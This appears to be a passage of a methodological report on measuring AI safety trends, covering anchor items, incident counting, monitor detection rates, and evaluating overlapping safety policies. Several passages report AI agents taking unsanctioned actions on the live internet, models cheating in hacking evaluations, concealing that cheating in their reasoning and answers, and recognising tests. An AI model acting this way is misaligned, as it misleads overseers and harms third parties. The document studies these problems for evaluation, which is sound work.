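### Anchor items, chains and item response models

An overlap run needs a working copy of the old system. If there isn't one, the tester can use anchor items, which are questions or tasks that appear unchanged in both the old and new tests. The tester scores the new system on the whole new test, then compares its results on the anchor items with the old system's earlier results on them.

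Suppose the old system solved 60% of the old test, including 50% of the anchor items, which appear in both tests. The new system solved 55% of the new test, including 65% of the anchor items. The overall score fell by five points, but the score on the anchor items rose by 15, so the new test is probably harder and the new system more capable. METR's revision left 102 tasks unchanged, and these could serve as anchors.

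Anchor items must stay equally difficult, and the two systems' results on them should fairly predict their results on the rest of the test. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. If anchor items leak into a model's training data, they become easier for that model but not for older ones. When METR checked for this by excluding its public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop comes from a few tasks of a type the model is good at. Either way, a handful of public tasks would have made a poor anchor. Secret anchor items are safer, but outsiders can't inspect them.

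Chain-linking joins several tests by multiplying the ratios of failure rates between neighbouring versions. If the ratio from test A to test B is 1.67, and the ratio from B to C is 0.9, the ratio from A to C is about 1.5. A failure rate of 15% on test C then corresponds to 10% on test A, although no system has taken both. The calculation assumes that each ratio holds for systems other than the one used to measure it. Errors also accumulate, so if each ratio is uncertain by 10% and the errors are independent, a chain of four ratios is uncertain by about 20%.

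METR's trend since 2019 combines the two suites more simply, using the old suite's scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the new suite's scores for later models, without adjustment. This in effect assumes a ratio of 1 for the early models. The trend's doubling time is still 196 days, as it was on the old suite alone. But both versions of GPT-4 scored much lower on the new suite. If the earlier models would have too, the trend should be somewhat steeper.

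Item response models take a different approach, estimating the ability of each system and the difficulty of each item on one scale. The basic formula for the chance that a system passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Take one system with an ability of 1 and another with an ability of 2, and set a to 1. On an item of difficulty 0, they pass 73% and 88% of the time. On an item of difficulty 2, they pass 27% and 50%. The gap between them is 15 points on the easy item and 23 on the hard one, but the difference in ability is 1 in both cases. Testers can therefore replace items without breaking the series, as long as enough items or systems connect the old set to the new.

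METR's time horizon method is close to an item response model. The horizon corresponds to ability and the time a human needs corresponds to difficulty, both on a logarithmic scale. METR takes difficulty from human timings, whereas most item response models estimate it from the results. METR also fits a slope for each AI model, while the usual formula has one for each item. The human timings are a weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite and estimated the rest.

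The basic formula assumes that a single ability explains the results, so a stronger system should do at least as well as a weaker one on every item. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A single scale can still be a useful summary, but it will hide some real losses. For safety, doing worse on one type of attack may matter more than a higher average score.

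Item response models also can't measure ability much beyond the difficulty of the hardest items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To fit these models, testers need results for individual items, or at least for groups of items of similar difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that an overall percentage alone isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. When a company publishes only that percentage, METR has to assume an average slope from other data.

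None of these methods solves the problem of models recognising tests, because a model may recognise the old test as easily as the new one. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the model's test results with a sample of its real use. Changes in elicitation are easier to handle. AISI kept the token limit at 2.5 million for its long-run series, knowing that this understated what the best models could do, and reported separately that higher limits gave better results. An evaluator needs the fixed-limit series to measure change and the results at higher limits to judge how dangerous a model is now.

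### What new reporting rules do to incident counts

An incident count depends on how many incidents happen and on what share of them people find and report:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share reported

Suppose a company has 50 incidents a quarter and reports 20% of them, so the public sees 10. A new law then raises the reported share to 60%, and a new safeguard cuts actual incidents to 30 a quarter. The public now sees 18, an 80% increase, even though actual incidents fell by 40%.

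Voluntary disclosure has the same effect. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). An evaluator who counts these cases by publication date would think OpenAI got worse in the autumn, while one who counts them by event date would think it got much better after June. Counting by event date is more useful, but the latest months are probably incomplete because companies can take months to find and publish a case. The 19 cases also don't show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of a company that has published none.

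The legal duties are narrower than these disclosures. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

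In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to different deadlines. After learning of an incident, they must make an initial report within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A break-in that injured nobody could count as a serious breach under the Code but fall outside SB 53. Adding the two sets of reports would mix definitions and count some events twice.

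SB 53 exempts both sets of reports from public records requests, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Evaluators won't be able to use these summaries to compare companies. The first summary also can't show whether incidents rose or fell when the law took effect, because there is no earlier official count to compare it with.

Bridge-coding would also help make incident counts comparable when a definition changes. An agency can classify all the incidents from one period under both the old and new definitions. If 40 meet the old definition and 60 meet the new one, the agency can multiply earlier counts by 1.5. This corrects only for the change in definition and can't recover incidents that nobody recorded because no rule required it.

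### Denominators

Even a complete count is hard to interpret without knowing how much the models were used. If incidents rise from 12 to 18 while agents' working hours rise from one million to three million, the rate falls from 12 to 6 per million hours. People judging a safeguard will mainly want the rate, but those concerned with the total harm to the public will want the count, which rose by half.

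In July 2026, AISI's AI agents attacked real people and organisations during a hacking test, though AISI believes they caused no harm. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts, or roughly 16 per 100. OpenAI had also published 19 cases by October, but without a denominator, so the two rates can't be compared. AISI's rate applies only to similar conditions, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, which doesn't reflect how the public uses these models.

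The choice of denominator can change whether incidents appear to rise or fall. An agent that works for a day has many more chances to misbehave than a chatbot answering one question, so incidents per user may rise simply because people switch from chatbots to agents. Incidents per agent-hour would be a fairer measure in that case, but an hour formatting a spreadsheet would still count the same as an hour with administrator access. A better denominator is the number of situations in which the incident could have happened, such as hours when an agent had both internet access and a hacking task.

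Dividing incident counts by the amount of data searched is particularly risky. When Anthropic widened its search for unauthorised access from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, the number of incidents found rose only from three to four. The rate per transcript would appear to fall about 2,500-fold, mainly because Anthropic had started searching places where such incidents were less likely.

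Evaluators also need to decide what counts as one incident and use that definition throughout. The Hugging Face breach involved many agents, so it could count as one incident or as one for each agent that took part. Counting it once suits a study of how often safeguards fail badly, while counting each agent suits a study of how agents behave. Serious incidents are rare, so an evaluator may need many months of data before the rates are reliable.

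### Checking for missing incidents

AISI's study of cheating in hacking tests shows how to check a count. The study used an AI monitor to read the record of each run and flag attempts to break the rules. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Counting only sampling error, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%, so the differences between the three OpenAI models may be due to chance.

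AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. To estimate how many it missed, AISI tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found. If a monitor catches 80% of real cases and raises no false alarms, the true rate is the measured rate divided by 0.8, so 14.1% becomes 17.6%. This correction assumes that the examples people found are as easy for the monitor to catch as the rest. If the monitor mostly misses the subtle cases that people also miss, the correction will be too small.

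By the same arithmetic, a better monitor can make a company look worse. If the company improves its monitor from catching 60% of cases to catching 90%, the incident count rises by half with no change in behaviour. The company can correct for this by running the new monitor on its old transcripts, if it kept them. This is another form of overlap run, and it usually costs little.

An auditor can also estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two ways of finding them. Suppose a monitor finds 40, staff report 25, and 10 appear in both lists. The monitor caught 10 of the 25 that staff reported, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were 40 / 0.4 = 100 incidents, of which the two lists together contain 55. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two lists are independent. If staff and the monitor tend to catch the same obvious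 cases, the real number is higher than 100.

Asking the models whether they cheated would not be a good audit. AISI found that they did not consistently admit it, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

### Company safety indexes

Indexes that grade companies on safety have the same weakness as tests, because their criteria tend to change with every edition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, used 42 indicators in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2024, 33 in July 2025 and 35 in December 2025. Over those editions, OpenAI's overall grade rose from D+ to C and then to C+. Some of that rise may be real improvement, but the panel of experts who set the grades also changed, and a different panel might have graded the same evidence differently.

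To find out whether a grade changed because of the company or the index, the index's publisher could ask the new panel to apply the new criteria to the previous year's evidence. If OpenAI's 2024 evidence earned a C from the 2025 panel, the first rise in its grade would be due to the index and not to the company. Rescoring even two or three companies this way would help, though the panel should not know which year's evidence it is reading. An evaluator who has only the published grades can compare scores on indicators that kept the same wording, or use the companies' rankings within each edition. But a company can rise in the rankings without improving if its competitors get worse.

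## Estimating an effect when several rules change within months

Even if an evaluator knows which policy text applied, has checked that the company followed it and can compare outcomes over time, they still have to estimate the counterfactual. How hard that is depends on the question. "Did Anthropic's policy reduce risk?" can mean at least four things, and the data may be enough to answer one of them but not the others.

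### Choosing which effect to estimate

| Effect of | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One clause | The same policy with and without it | The promise to filter requests for help with weapons |
| One version | That text against no policy, or against the previous text | Version 3.1 of the RSP |
| A bundle | Everything that changed in a period against no change | Version 3.1, the revised Roadmap and the new rules for reporting breaches |
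| A revisable policy | Adopting a policy and continuing to revise it, against having none | The RSP since September 2023 |

The people drafting the next version would most like to know the effect of each clause, since they can keep or drop each one, but this is usually the hardest effect to estimate. Zhu counted 86 material changes in the rewrite that produced version 3.0, all taking effect on the same day. If incidents then fell by 12, that drop would combine the effects of all 86 changes and anything else that happened at the time. More months of data would make the estimate of the total effect more precise but would not show how much each change contributed.

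The effect of having a revisable policy is less familiar but reasonable to ask about. Anthropic describes the RSP as "a living document", so anyone deciding whether companies should have such policies at all may want to include the effects of revisions, good and bad. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011) make a similar point about surgery in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*. Surgeons differ in skill, so "surgery" is several treatments, but a patient who has to decide whether to have an operation and can't choose the surgeon needs the average result across surgeons.

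SB 53 leaves most of a framework's content to developers, so California's lawmakers needed to know the average effect across the texts that developers would choose. A company's board choosing between two drafts needs to know the effect of each draft.

An effect can also vary over time, even for the same person or organisation, as Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*. The effect on these companies in spring 2026 is therefore a different quantity from the effect to expect at similar companies next year. They found that one such quantity can show a benefit while another shows harm, even with data from a well-run randomised trial. Evaluators should write down which effect they want to estimate before looking at the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose the one with the most pleasing result.

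### What a pooled estimate means

Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, give a definition that carries over easily from US states to companies. Let m stand for a version of a policy and 0 for no policy, and let Y(m) be the outcome a particular company would have under version m. The effect of that version on that company is

Y(m) − Y(0)

For a company that has the policy, the evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Comparing two versions is a little easier in one respect. The effect of moving from version 3.0 to 3.1 is Y(3.1) − Y(3.0), so the evaluator doesn't need to know the outcome with no policy at all.

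Many studies record only whether a policy existed, not which version. Treating different versions as one policy is called coarsening. Rubinstein and colleagues give the example of the databases that US states use to track prescriptions of opioids and other controlled drugs. Some states require doctors or pharmacists to check the database before supplying a drug, while others only require them to register. Research suggests that requiring a check has a stronger effect on prescribing, but a study that codes both policies as "has a database" averages their effects.

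The average can then change even when the policies stay the same. In a hypothetical example, version 1 of a safety framework cuts incidents by 30% and version 2 cuts them by 5% at every company that adopts them.

| | Version 1 (30% cut) | Version 2 (5% cut) | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 80% of companies | 20% | 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25% |
| Later adopters | 20% of companies | 80% | 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10% |

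An evaluator who recorded only whether each company had a framework would see the effect fall from 25% to 10%. They might conclude that frameworks wear off, or that later adopters take them less seriously, when the only difference is which version companies chose. The same arithmetic can create a false interaction between two policies. If the companies in the first group had outside audits and those in the second did not, audits would appear to make frameworks two and a half times as effective. Rubinstein and colleagues prove more generally that if versions have different effects and companies use different versions, the pooled effect will vary between companies even when each version has the same effect at every company.

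VanderWeele and Hernan show that a pooled estimate can still be read as a comparison between a world where everyone gets the treatment, each in the version they would actually have received, and a world where nobody gets it. The evaluator doesn't need to know who received which version. But the result holds only for the current way of assigning versions. The 25% in the example is a good forecast for new adopters only if about 80% of them would choose version 1. Most of the changes that Zhu traced in real frameworks weakened or removed commitments, so if weaker commitments protect less, an average from the early years will overstate how well the policies now in force work.

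This reading also requires the evaluator to control for anything that influences both whether a company adopts a policy and which version it picks. Suppose companies that sell to governments are more likely to adopt a framework and also more likely to choose the strict version. The strict version will then be more common among adopters than it would be if every company had to have a framework. The estimate would therefore exaggerate what a universal requirement could achieve, even if having government customers affected incidents in no other way.

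Scores that add up many features of a policy have the same problem. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) describes a study of 76,362 nurses that used an index of social integration. The most integrated quarter developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than the least integrated quarter. Only one of the index's four components, attending religious services, showed evidence of an association with heart disease. Similarly, if companies with higher scores on Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria have fewer incidents, one or two criteria could account for the whole difference. A company that raised its score by improving on the other criteria would then not reduce its incidents.

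### When pooling is safe

When each version of a policy lasts only a few weeks, an evaluator can pool versions to get more months of data. Pooling does little harm if the differences between the versions don't matter for the outcome being studied. VanderWeele and Hernan note that a difference can be irrelevant for one outcome and important for another. Version 3.2 of the RSP gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. This change is unlikely to have affected how many harmful requests got past Anthropic's filters in May 2026, so a study of the filters could treat versions 3.1 and 3.2 as one policy, but a study of outside reviews would have to separate them.

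The evaluator should therefore decide for each outcome which policy versions to pool, using a clause-by-clause record such as Zhu's. They should also check whether practice changed while the clause stayed the same. Rubinstein and colleagues treat differences in funding, timing and enforcement as further versions of a policy, because two states with identical laws may carry them out differently. For example, the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters means that the company's promise to run them had two versions in practice, even though the wording didn't change.

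In *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026) try to recover versions of a treatment that nobody recorded. They fit a model in which the outcomes under one treatment come from several overlapping groups, then estimate the difference between the groups. The method relies on strong assumptions: that each group matches an actual way of delivering the treatment, that nothing unmeasured affects both the version and the outcome, and that outcomes within each group follow a bell curve. A dozen companies also supply far too few outcomes to fit such a model with any confidence, so saving the texts and logs at the time is much better.

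### When a second policy follows the first

Even when a version of a policy is perfectly recorded, its effect is hard to separate from those of co-occurring policies, which the same body adopts close together in time. Researchers often ignore these other policies. In an earlier review of 145 evaluations of US opioid policies, 94 controlled for no other policy.

Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, measured how much this matters. They started with the real yearly rate of opioid deaths in each of the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016. They then picked 5 or 30 states at random, pretended that these had adopted two policies, and altered their death rates to include the effects of both. Because they knew the true effects, they could see how far off the usual statistical models' estimates were.

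They varied the size of the effects from nothing to a 20% cut in deaths, and the gap between the two policies from less than a year to about ten years. They also varied whether the same policy always came first and whether the effects were immediate or built up over three years. They generated 5,000 datasets for each combination.

They tested two models. The autoregressive model predicts each year's death rate partly from the previous year's. The two-way fixed effects model, a common form of difference-in-differences, gives each state its own baseline and each year its own nationwide shift. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect of the first policy of interest, as a percentage of its true effect.

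| Model | Second policy in the model? | 0–1 years apart | 3–4 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | No | 82% | About −7% |
| Two-way fixed effects | No | 90% | 45% |
| Autoregressive | Yes | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The large errors arise when a model leaves out one of two policies that start close together. If each policy cuts deaths by 10% and both start on the same day, the model will estimate the included policy's effect as 20%, an error of 100%. The error shrinks as the start dates move apart, because the data then include years in which only one policy was in force.

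Adding the second policy to the model almost removed the bias, but the estimates were much less precise when the policies started within a year of each other. Precision improved once the start dates were three or four years apart and changed little after that. An imprecise estimate can easily lead a researcher to report that a policy had no detectable effect when it worked. The estimates were even less precise when effects built up over three years. For policies less than a year apart, the variance was then eight times as large, which makes the margin of error nearly three times as wide.

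Some of the bias returned when the same policy always came first, even with both policies in the model. Griffin and colleagues found that the model overestimated the first policy's effect by 11–23% and underestimated the second's by 6–24%. Each policy can be observed alone in some states when the order varies, but a fixed order means the second is never observed without the first, so the model attributes some of the second's effect to the first. The bias was largest for small effects, reaching 25–30% when the true effect was a 5% cut. Griffin and colleagues cite cannabis laws as a real case, since every state that legalised recreational use had already legalised medical use.

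AI safety frameworks meet most of the unfavourable conditions. Successive versions at one company are weeks or months apart, and they come in a fixed order, since a company adopts version 3.0 before version 3.1. Many of the measures, such as monitoring, take time to build. Zhu's data cover 12 companies, compared with 50 states. Griffin and colleagues got better results when they added states that had adopted only one of the two policies, but companies that have done so are scarce. The simulation also assumed throughout that a policy has the same effect everywhere, which is doubtful for a clause in a safety framework.

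An evaluator can often measure outcomes weekly or monthly, whereas the simulation used yearly data. The gap of three or four years might therefore shrink if the number of measurements between the policies matters more than the time between them. Griffin and colleagues didn't test this, and more frequent measurement wouldn't help with effects that take a year to appear. The order of some changes also varies across companies. Google DeepMind published a major revision before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic published one after it. If the two revisions were similar enough to count as one kind of policy, the difference in order would help separate the effect of revising from the effect of the law.

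Evaluators can estimate the likely errors before they start. RAND's *Concurrent Policies Simulation Tool* lets users change the conditions and see how each model performs on the opioid data, and the code behind the study accepts other outcome data. Someone planning a study of AI incidents could enter monthly counts for a dozen companies and add the effects of two invented policies that start a month apart. They could then check whether any model recovers those effects, and skip the study if none does.

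### How long it takes to detect an effect

Assume now that only one rule changes, and it cuts a company's incidents from four a month to two. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power), using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a rule does nothing. How many months of data do they need?

If incidents happen independently, the count varies by chance around its average, and busier periods vary more. Taking the square root of the count gets rid of this complication, because the square root has a standard deviation of about ½ whatever the average is. With n months before the rule and n months after:

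1. The expected counts are 4n before and 2n after.
2. Their square roots differ by √(4n) − √(2n) = (2 − 1.414)√n = 0.586√n.
3. The standard deviation of that difference is √(¼ + ¼) = 0.707.
4. A 5% test with 80% power needs a difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations, so 0.586√n = 2.80 × 0.707 = 1.98.
5. Therefore √n = 3.38 and n = 11.4.

The evaluator needs about 11 months on each side of a rule change, or nearly two years in all. The versions of the RSP that began between February and May 2026 lasted 27 to 43 days each.

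Even if the new version of the rule stopped incidents completely, 27 days would usually be too short to detect the effect. If the rule did nothing and the periods before and after the change were equally long, each incident would be as likely to fall in one as in the other. The chance that all the incidents fell in the same period would then be 2 × (½)⁵ = 6% for five incidents, just above the 5% standard, and 3% for six. The company could therefore detect the effect only if it had at least six incidents in the 27 days before the change. With an average of four a month, that happens only about 15% of the time.

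For other rates, the same steps give

months on each side = 3.92 / (√before − √after)²

where "before" and "after" are the monthly averages. If the rule cuts incidents from four a month to three, the evaluator needs 55 months on each side. If the company has 40 incidents a month and the rule halves them, 1.1 months is enough, or about 35 days. A version that lasted 43 days would then be just long enough to study, though one that lasted 27 days would not. Common events, such as alerts from a monitor or attacks that get past one layer of safeguards, are therefore more useful than rare disasters, as long as they tend to rise and fall with the serious incidents.

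These figures are optimistic. Real incidents come in clusters, since one flaw can cause several in a week. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, it also doubles the time needed, to about 23 months on each side. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes the rate. Over two years, a company will release several new models and give them more work, so waiting for more data reduces the error due to chance but increases confounding. The standard way to address confounding is to compare the company with others.

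### A dozen companies that copy one another

There are few companies to compare, so a study could reliably detect only large effects. Rubinstein and colleagues calculate that even if a policy were assigned at random to 25 of the 50 US states, a study would have adequate power only for effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The standard deviation here measures how much outcomes differ between states. The same calculation for six companies with a policy and six without gives about 1.8 standard deviations. Measuring each company repeatedly would help somewhat, but it wouldn't make up for having so few companies.

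Methods for comparing companies also assume that one company's policy doesn't affect another's outcome. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing an analytic approach*, list this among the basic assumptions of policy evaluation and warn that it is most likely to fail between neighbouring states. It is likely to fail between any two AI companies, because they hire one another's staff and read one another's research. Anthropic has also credited its first RSP with prompting similar frameworks at its rivals.

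In the difference-in-differences example from the beginning, successful attacks per 1,000 fell by 18 at company A and by 9 at company B, so the estimated effect was 9. If 4 of the 9 at company B came from copying part of A's rule, B would have improved by only 5 without the copying, and the rule's effect on A was 18 − 5 = 13. This method therefore underestimates a rule's effect more when competitors benefit more from copying it.

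Spillovers can also make a rule look better than it is. If A's rule stops 12 real attacks a month but half of those attackers turn to B, A's count falls by 12 and B's rises by 6. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −18 attacks a month, although total attacks fall by only 6.

Laws can also spread a policy from one company to others. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If the law requires all companies to adopt a practice that one of them invented, researchers who later study its effect will see the competitors improve and treat that improvement as part of the background trend.

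Under version 3.4 of the RSP, some of Anthropic's commitments apply only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A competitor's decision can therefore change what Anthropic has to do without any change to the text. Anthropic also argues that what matters for society is the total risk from all developers, because a company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. If that total risk is the outcome of interest, no company can serve as a comparison, since there is only one AI industry.

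Companies adopted their frameworks at different times, and researchers can try to use this staggered adoption to estimate a policy's effect by comparing companies that have adopted it with those that have not yet. The older two-way fixed effects method also uses earlier adopters as a comparison, and its estimate can be badly wrong as a result. Suppose company A adopts a rule in January and gets better at applying it, so that the rule prevents 10 attacks per 1,000 by June and 20 by December. Company B adopts the same rule in July, and by December the rule prevents 10 per 1,000 there. Both companies improve by 10 between June and December, so comparing them shows no effect of B's rule.

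Newer methods avoid this by using only companies without the policy as comparisons. But all 12 companies in Zhu's data now have a framework, so none are left to compare with those that adopt one. Companies outside these 12 might differ in too many other ways. Evaluators can still study revisions, since companies revise at different times, but each comparison company will be working under some version of its own policy. Companies that plan to adopt a rule may also start following it early, as they do with laws.

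When companies adopt policies at different times, an effect that grows could mean that the policies work better the longer they are in force, or that conditions have become more favourable. Rubinstein and colleagues note that company-level data can't separate the two without further assumptions. For AI, these conditions include the models. A filter might catch more attacks each month because its operators are learning, or because newer models are easier to protect.

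A synthetic control is a weighted mix of other companies, chosen so that its outcomes closely match those of the company under study before the policy began. The estimated effect is the gap between the two afterwards. The method suits a policy that only one company has, but if the companies with the largest weights copied the policy, the mix no longer shows what would have happened without it. The method also needs a long record from before the policy, and few of the outcomes that evaluators now track have records from before September 2023.

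With so few companies, the usual significance test for a synthetic control also cannot find an effect significant at the 5% level, however large the effect is. The researcher pretends that each of the other companies adopted the policy and checks how often the estimated effect is as large as the one for the company that did adopt it. With one company under study and 11 others, the best possible result is that the company under study has the largest of the 12 estimates. The probability of that by chance is 1/12, or 8.3%.

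An evaluator could use an interrupted time series to study one company on its own, without comparing it to others. This method fits a trend to the outcomes before a policy, then estimates how much the level and slope change afterwards. It assumes that the old trend would have continued without the policy, which is hard to believe of AI for more than a few months. It also needs enough measurements in each period. A policy version that lasts 27 days provides about four weekly measurements, from which the evaluator has to estimate both changes.

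Griswold, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Bias and Precision in State Policy Evaluations*, compared seven methods on simulated policies whose effects grew, faded, stopped or moved erratically, and found that the best method depended on the pattern. When the effect faded, a form of synthetic control had less bias than the others but was less precise, while autoregressive models gave steadier estimates but understated their uncertainty. A safety framework's effect could follow any of these patterns. It might grow as staff learn to apply the framework, or fade as models become too capable for its tests. Evaluators should say in advance which pattern they expect and choose a method to suit it.

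### Reporting a range

Since these assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, Rubinstein and colleagues suggest estimating a range for each state and reporting how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the result. Their method also works for a single company, but the estimate still has to come from comparing that company with others.

The first step is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate. The evaluator then applies the same method to earlier periods, when there was no policy and the right answer was zero, and records how far off it was. The size of those errors, multiplied by a number Z, becomes the allowance for error:

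range = estimate ± Z × (largest earlier error)

The original estimate for company A was a fall of 9 successful attacks per 1,000. If the method missed A's actual figure by 2, 4 and 3 in three earlier periods, its largest error was 4.

| Z | Allowance for error | Range for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 1 | 4 | −13 to −5 |
| 2 | 8 | −17 to −1 |
| 3 | 12 | −21 to +3 |

The range first includes zero when Z is 9 / 4 = 2.25, which is called the tipping point. The evaluator can therefore report that the rule reduced successful attacks unless the method's error this time was more than 2.25 times its largest previous error. Readers who think an error that large is likely, perhaps because A released a new model that month or B copied the rule, can reject the conclusion without redoing the analysis.

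Z is easy to abuse because someone who wants a firm result can choose a small value. Publishing the whole table and fixing the main value in advance both help. The errors from three quiet periods in 2024 are also a limited guide to how badly the method could fail in the summer of 2026, and with only three periods, the largest error depends on luck.

Rubinstein and colleagues tried the method on the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which about half the states adopted in 2014. They estimated the expansion's effect on the number of clinicians who prescribed large amounts of buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. With Z set to 2, the range excluded zero in only two of 50 states. The expansion apparently reduced the number of such prescribers in Illinois and increased it in New Mexico. Both results held in six of eight versions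 of the analysis. Rubinstein and colleagues regard this as strong evidence, but the ranges have no formal statistical guarantee, and with 50 states, one or two could look conclusive by chance.

They also ran simulations with 15, 25 and 50 states. Their ranges generally contained the true effect for a given state more often than conventional confidence intervals did, and more often got its direction right. They acknowledge that this comparison favours their ranges, because conventional intervals are designed to capture an average and not the effect in one state. With 15 or 25 states, their ranges contained the true effects in states that had not adopted the policy slightly less often than the conventional intervals did.

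Those states are harder because the evaluator has to predict both what a policy would do where nobody has tried it and which version the state would adopt. A cautious evaluator can calculate a range for every version and report the span of all of them. If version 1 would cut a company's incidents by 25–35% and version 2 by 0–10%, the estimated effect of telling that company to adopt "a framework" is a cut of 0–35%. A regulator who can specify the version gets a much narrower forecast.

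Making a policy compulsory may also change how well companies carry it out. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to allow for this. Ordinary confounding might leave the effect between L and U. The paper adds a term K for the difference between outcomes when people end up with a treatment naturally and outcomes when someone imposes it, which moves the range to L − K and U − K. Suppose voluntary adopters of a rule prevented between 5 and 15 incidents a year, and up to 8 of those might have been due to the companies' enthusiasm for a rule they had chosen. K is then between 0 and 8, and a law requiring the rule would prevent between −3 and 15 incidents a year. The evaluator has to choose K by judgement, but leaving it out means assuming it is zero.

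An evaluator who has a range for the combined effect of several changes can also get a range for one of them by assuming limits on the effects of the others. Suppose A introduced a second safeguard in the same month as its new rule, so that −17 to −1 is the effect of the two together. Engineers who know the second safeguard agree that it did no harm and prevented at most 5 attacks per 1,000. If it prevented none, the rule's effect could be as large as −17. If it prevented 5 and the two together prevented only 1, the rule added 4. The range for the rule alone is therefore −17 to +4. The evaluator can report that the month's changes probably helped, but that the data don't show whether the rule did.

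## What studies of COVID-19 restrictions could and could not separate

The same problem arose in the spring of 2020, when governments closed schools, banned events and confined people to their homes within weeks, and often days, of one another. Researchers who wanted to know which measures slowed COVID-19 had far better data than anyone has on AI safety, including daily counts of cases and deaths, dozens of countries to compare, and public records of what each government had ordered and when. They also had a well-tested theory of how infections spread. Their estimates still differed widely. *How did governmental interventions affect the spread of COVID-19 in European countries?* (Post, Regis and colleagues, 2021) cites two early studies of the same months. One estimated that lockdown cut transmission by about 50%, and the other estimated about 5%.

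### Five measures in eleven countries

The best-known attempt is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London. It estimated how five measures affected the reproduction number, R, in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. The measures were self-isolation, social distancing, school closures, bans on public events and lockdown. R is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, and an epidemic shrinks when R is below 1. Countries kept changing how many people they tested, which made case counts hard to compare, so the study used deaths to estimate infections some weeks earlier.

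In their model, R could change only on days when a government introduced a measure. They assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect everywhere, except that the last one introduced in each country could have an extra, country-specific effect. On these assumptions, they estimated that R fell from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, a reduction of 82%, and that lockdown alone cut it by 81% (interval 75% to 87%). Flaxman and colleagues said the effects of the other four measures were "not identifiable" because governments had introduced them so close together.

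They also estimated that the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths, compared with a Europe in which R stayed at its starting level. The team acknowledged that people would have become more careful without any orders, which makes the estimate too high. But it also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused.

### How the last measure gets the credit

A model like this can credit lockdown with work that something else did. Suppose that R starts at 4 and falls steadily to 0.8 over 16 days, entirely because people are frightened and stay away from one another. The government closes schools on day 0, bans events on day 4 and orders a lockdown on day 8, and none of these has any effect. A model that allows R to change only on those three days will fit something close to the average R in each stretch:

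| Days | Newest measure | Average R | Cut credited to that measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | School closure | 3.6 | 10% |
| 4–8 | Events ban | 2.8 | 22% |
| 8–56 | Lockdown | 0.93 | 67% |

Lockdown is credited with most of the drop in transmission because it came last, so all the weeks of low transmission follow it. The result would be the same if school closures had caused the entire drop but families had taken two weeks to change their routines. The effects are even harder to separate in real data, because deaths follow infections by three to four weeks on average and the delay varies from person to person.

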